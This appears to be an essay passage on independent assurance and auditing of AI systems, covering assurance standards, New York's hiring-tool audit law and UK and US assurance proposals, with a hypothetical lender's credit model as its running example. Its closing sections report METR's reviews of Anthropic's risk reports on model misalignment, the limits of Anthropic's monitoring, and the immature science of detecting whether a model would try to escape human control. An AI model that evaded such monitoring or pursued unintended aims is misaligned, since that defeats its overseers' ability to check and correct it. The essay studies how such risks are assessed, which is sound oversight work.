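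The defence works better for some regimes than for others. Under bank guidance, people who did not build the model should compare its predictions with what happened. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to evaluate its performance, but lets it choose what to measure and how large an error to tolerate. The AI Act falls between them because it requires accuracy and monitoring, but for most Annex III systems the first outsider to examine the evidence may be a regulator, after a complaint.

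Raposo's objection that the Act requires too much and the complaint that compliance proves too little can both be right. A small lender could spend a year on documentation and still never learn whether its officers catch bad advice. Simplified forms reduce the work without improving the evidence. Supervisors could improve the evidence using powers they already have, since the Act lets them request a system's documentation and logs. They could ask the lender for the records of 2,000 loans from the previous year, compare predicted and actual defaults, and only then read the technical file to check whether it matches the system's behaviour.

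## Who should check the organisation's claims?

The people who write an assurance case usually share its assumptions, so the lender's board, customers and supervisors have to decide whose checks to rely on. If the lender also licensed its pipeline to a building society, five kinds of checker could examine the lender's claim that predicted default rates are within one percentage point of actual rates.

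| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The data scientists who built the model | Everything | They know the model best, but perhaps not lending or the law | None | The lender |
| The lender's validation team | Nearly everything | Strong, if the lender hires well | Partial: different managers, same employer | The lender |
| The building society | Its own results, plus whatever the contract gives it | It knows its borrowers, but may have no statistician | High, though nobody likes to admit a bad purchase | The building society |
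| An outside assessor | What the lender agrees to show | Varies widely | No stake in the pipeline, but a wish for repeat business | Usually the lender |
| The regulator | Whatever records it has the power to demand | It sees many lenders, but has few staff for each | High | The industry through a levy, or taxpayers |

Checkers with more access to the system tend to be less independent, and different checkers are likely to find different faults. The builders are best placed to find coding errors. The validation team might ask why the training data contain no refused applicants, and the building society might discover that its retired members default less often than the score predicts. A regulator that supervises 30 lenders could notice that they all depend on the same credit file. An outside assessor therefore adds to the internal checks but cannot replace them.

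Outside auditors can lose their independence when the organisation they check pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had a sample of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

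The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. It is also easier to measure emissions again than to recheck a judgement about a model. But the lender could copy the experiment's main features cheaply. Its risk committee, rather than the head of lending, could choose and pay the assessor, and a second firm could repeat part of the work.

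### What does an assurance opinion promise?

ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard for opinions on matters other than past financial statements, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion that the lender's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing has come to the assessor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

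Suppose the lender states that fewer than 1% of its recommendations break its written credit policy, when the true figure is 2%. ISAE 3000 prescribes no sample sizes, but an assessor might trace 60 recommendations for limited assurance and 300 for reasonable assurance. A random sample of 60 would contain no breach about 30% of the time, while a sample of 300 would contain none about once in 400 times. A customer who hears that a firm has "assured" the pipeline should therefore check the exact wording to see which level of assurance the firm gave.

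Either kind of opinion needs criteria against which the assessor judges the claim. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers of the opinion must be able to see them. The claim "the pipeline is fair" does not meet these requirements because it doesn't specify a measure of fairness. Amsterdam's welfare model treated Dutch applicants worse on one measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on three others, so two competent assessors could have reached opposite opinions. An assessor can test a narrower claim, such as that predicted default rates are within one percentage point of actual rates for men and for women in every score band.

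*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out such audits, also bases audits on stated criteria. This makes opinions comparable, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever sets the criteria. If the lender chose a margin of ten percentage points instead of one, it could get a favourable opinion on a very poor model, so readers should look at the criteria before the conclusion.

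### Who checks the certifiers?

An organisation with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied a certification body that it manages its AI systematically. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which includes rules on conflicts of interest. For example, a body that does a client's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how the body determines how long an audit should take.

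Both additions address weaknesses. An auditor who understands machine learning is more likely to ask about the missing refused applicants, and certifiers that compete on price have a reason to cut days from an audit. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), can then check the certifier against the standard. But the lender still chooses and pays its certifier, and the certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of the predictions, however good the auditor is.

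### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), includes a section on independent auditors.

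The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

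The law is also vague about the audit itself. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports what 155 students found when they searched for the published documents in autumn 2023. The students searched as if they were looking for a job and spent up to half an hour on each employer.

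| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices by email or decided that the law did not cover them. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether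 the employer needed one.

The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer could have a financial reason to withhold an audit, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate to sue.

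Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies. Many lacked demographic data, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and 50 of them advanced. If all 200 were women, the true ratio would be 0.77.

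For tools that produce scores, the law's measure is the ratio between the shares of each group scoring above the median, although the employer may interview far fewer than half the applicants. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the top 100 applicants, 70 men and 30 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.43.

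### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to the website AI Audits USA, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential compliance problems in a group of 32 companies where the city had found one.

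The Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Enforcement depended on complaints, and a candidate who does not know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI sells these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it more business. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

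New York's experience is weak evidence against compulsory audits in general, because the law left employers to decide whether they needed one. It does show that a better law would require employers to register every tool they use, including those they consider exempt, and auditors to send their reports straight to a public archive, so that a client could not hide a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central archive and a standard format.

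### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government has focused on the supply of good assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which it values at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are reduced. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of the current market.

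The roadmap names four problems:

- **Quality:** buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad, because technical standards are still developing. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UKAS had not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance.
- **Skills:** firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law, ethics, data governance and standards.
- **Information:** assessors often cannot get the data and documents they need. At the lender, the supplier of the language model might refuse to let an assessor see its training data.
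- **Innovation:** assessment methods have to keep up with rapidly changing systems.

According to ICAEW, the government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance. It could register or certify individual assessors, certify assurance processes, or accredit firms. The law firm Wiggin (2025) explains that the government started with individuals because it considered the market too young for general requirements on firms. The government also promised a skills framework, an innovation fund for new assurance methods, and a consortium to develop the profession.

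This order is sensible because a registered assessor could at least lose her registration for dishonest work. But registration would not determine what she must examine in a credit pipeline or how large an error she may accept. An earlier UK government report on AI assurance listed professionalisation and specialised skills among its priorities.

The plan has produced little so far. BCS, the professional body for computing, still describes the consortium's main products (a code for the profession and advice on registration and certification) as future work. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a paper from the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so that government's successor may not keep every commitment in it.

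### American proposals and the White House Accord

American proposals differ on who should do the checking. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, surveyed state laws, federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), describes five designs. The table lists a likely weakness of each.

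| Design | Likely weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Independent audits of certain uses, such as hiring | Organisations argue that their tool falls outside the definition |
| Private bodies that certify models against stated claims | Developers look for the most lenient certifier |
| One independent or semi-independent testing organisation | Its blind spots affect every assessment |
| A government body that approves systems before release | It needs scarce experts and may cause long delays |
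| Outside assessors who work inside AI companies | They may come to see the company's problems as the company does |

CDT supports independent assessment, since outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and bring different expertise. But it warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most serious risks, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. A certificate that shielded a company from lawsuits, for example, could leave people worse off than no certificate. CDT also notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. Independence does not solve this problem, because even an honest outsider who tests a sepsis model against billing codes will get the same misleading result as the vendor.

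The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments of 29 September 2026, takes a lighter approach. Companies that sign it agree to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. Anthropic is a signatory, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists three outside evaluators of its work: SecureBio, Accenture and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

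Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion article, that the Accord has a serious gap because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, and a firm could assess controls it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of assessors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would benefit from stricter rules about who may assess. The gap is still real, and the Gujarat experiment supports her concern about commercial ties.

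The Accord's commitments also cover only the companies that develop AI, not the organisations that use it. If the lender used an OpenAI model to judge excuses for missed payments, OpenAI's auditor might examine how OpenAI controls access to dangerous capabilities. But nobody would have checked whether the model can tell a genuine excuse from a false one, and the Accord would not require the lender to find out.

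### What METR added to Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said their best guess was that this conclusion was right, but they found the report's grounds for it inadequate. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence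 suggested.

The review changed the grounds for the conclusion but not the conclusion itself, and the grounds determine how long the conclusion will last. If the risk is low because the model has limited ability, a more capable model could end that protection, whereas good safeguards might still work. The lender might likewise credit its model for a year with few defaults, when an assessor would credit low unemployment. They would agree on this year's figure, but the board would need the assessor's explanation to prepare for a recession.

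The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic had announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

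For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had greater access but could publish less of its evidence. It saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing but cannot judge it.

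Outsiders can also check whether a company has crossed limits it set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Reviews can also lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

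None of this amounts to reasonable assurance in the accounting sense. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The science of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control is also immature. Without agreed criteria, METR can offer a well-informed judgement, but another competent evaluator might reach a different one.

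The lender is in a better position, because it can compare its predictions with whether borrowers default or repay. It could ask an assessor for reasonable assurance on its default predictions and use METR's terms for the rest. The assessor would work from the loan records instead of the lender's summary of them, publish her conclusions even if they were unfavourable, and say whether the lender had removed anything those conclusions depended on. The lender could withhold borrowers' names and account details to protect their privacy, but it would have no good reason to withhold the error rates.
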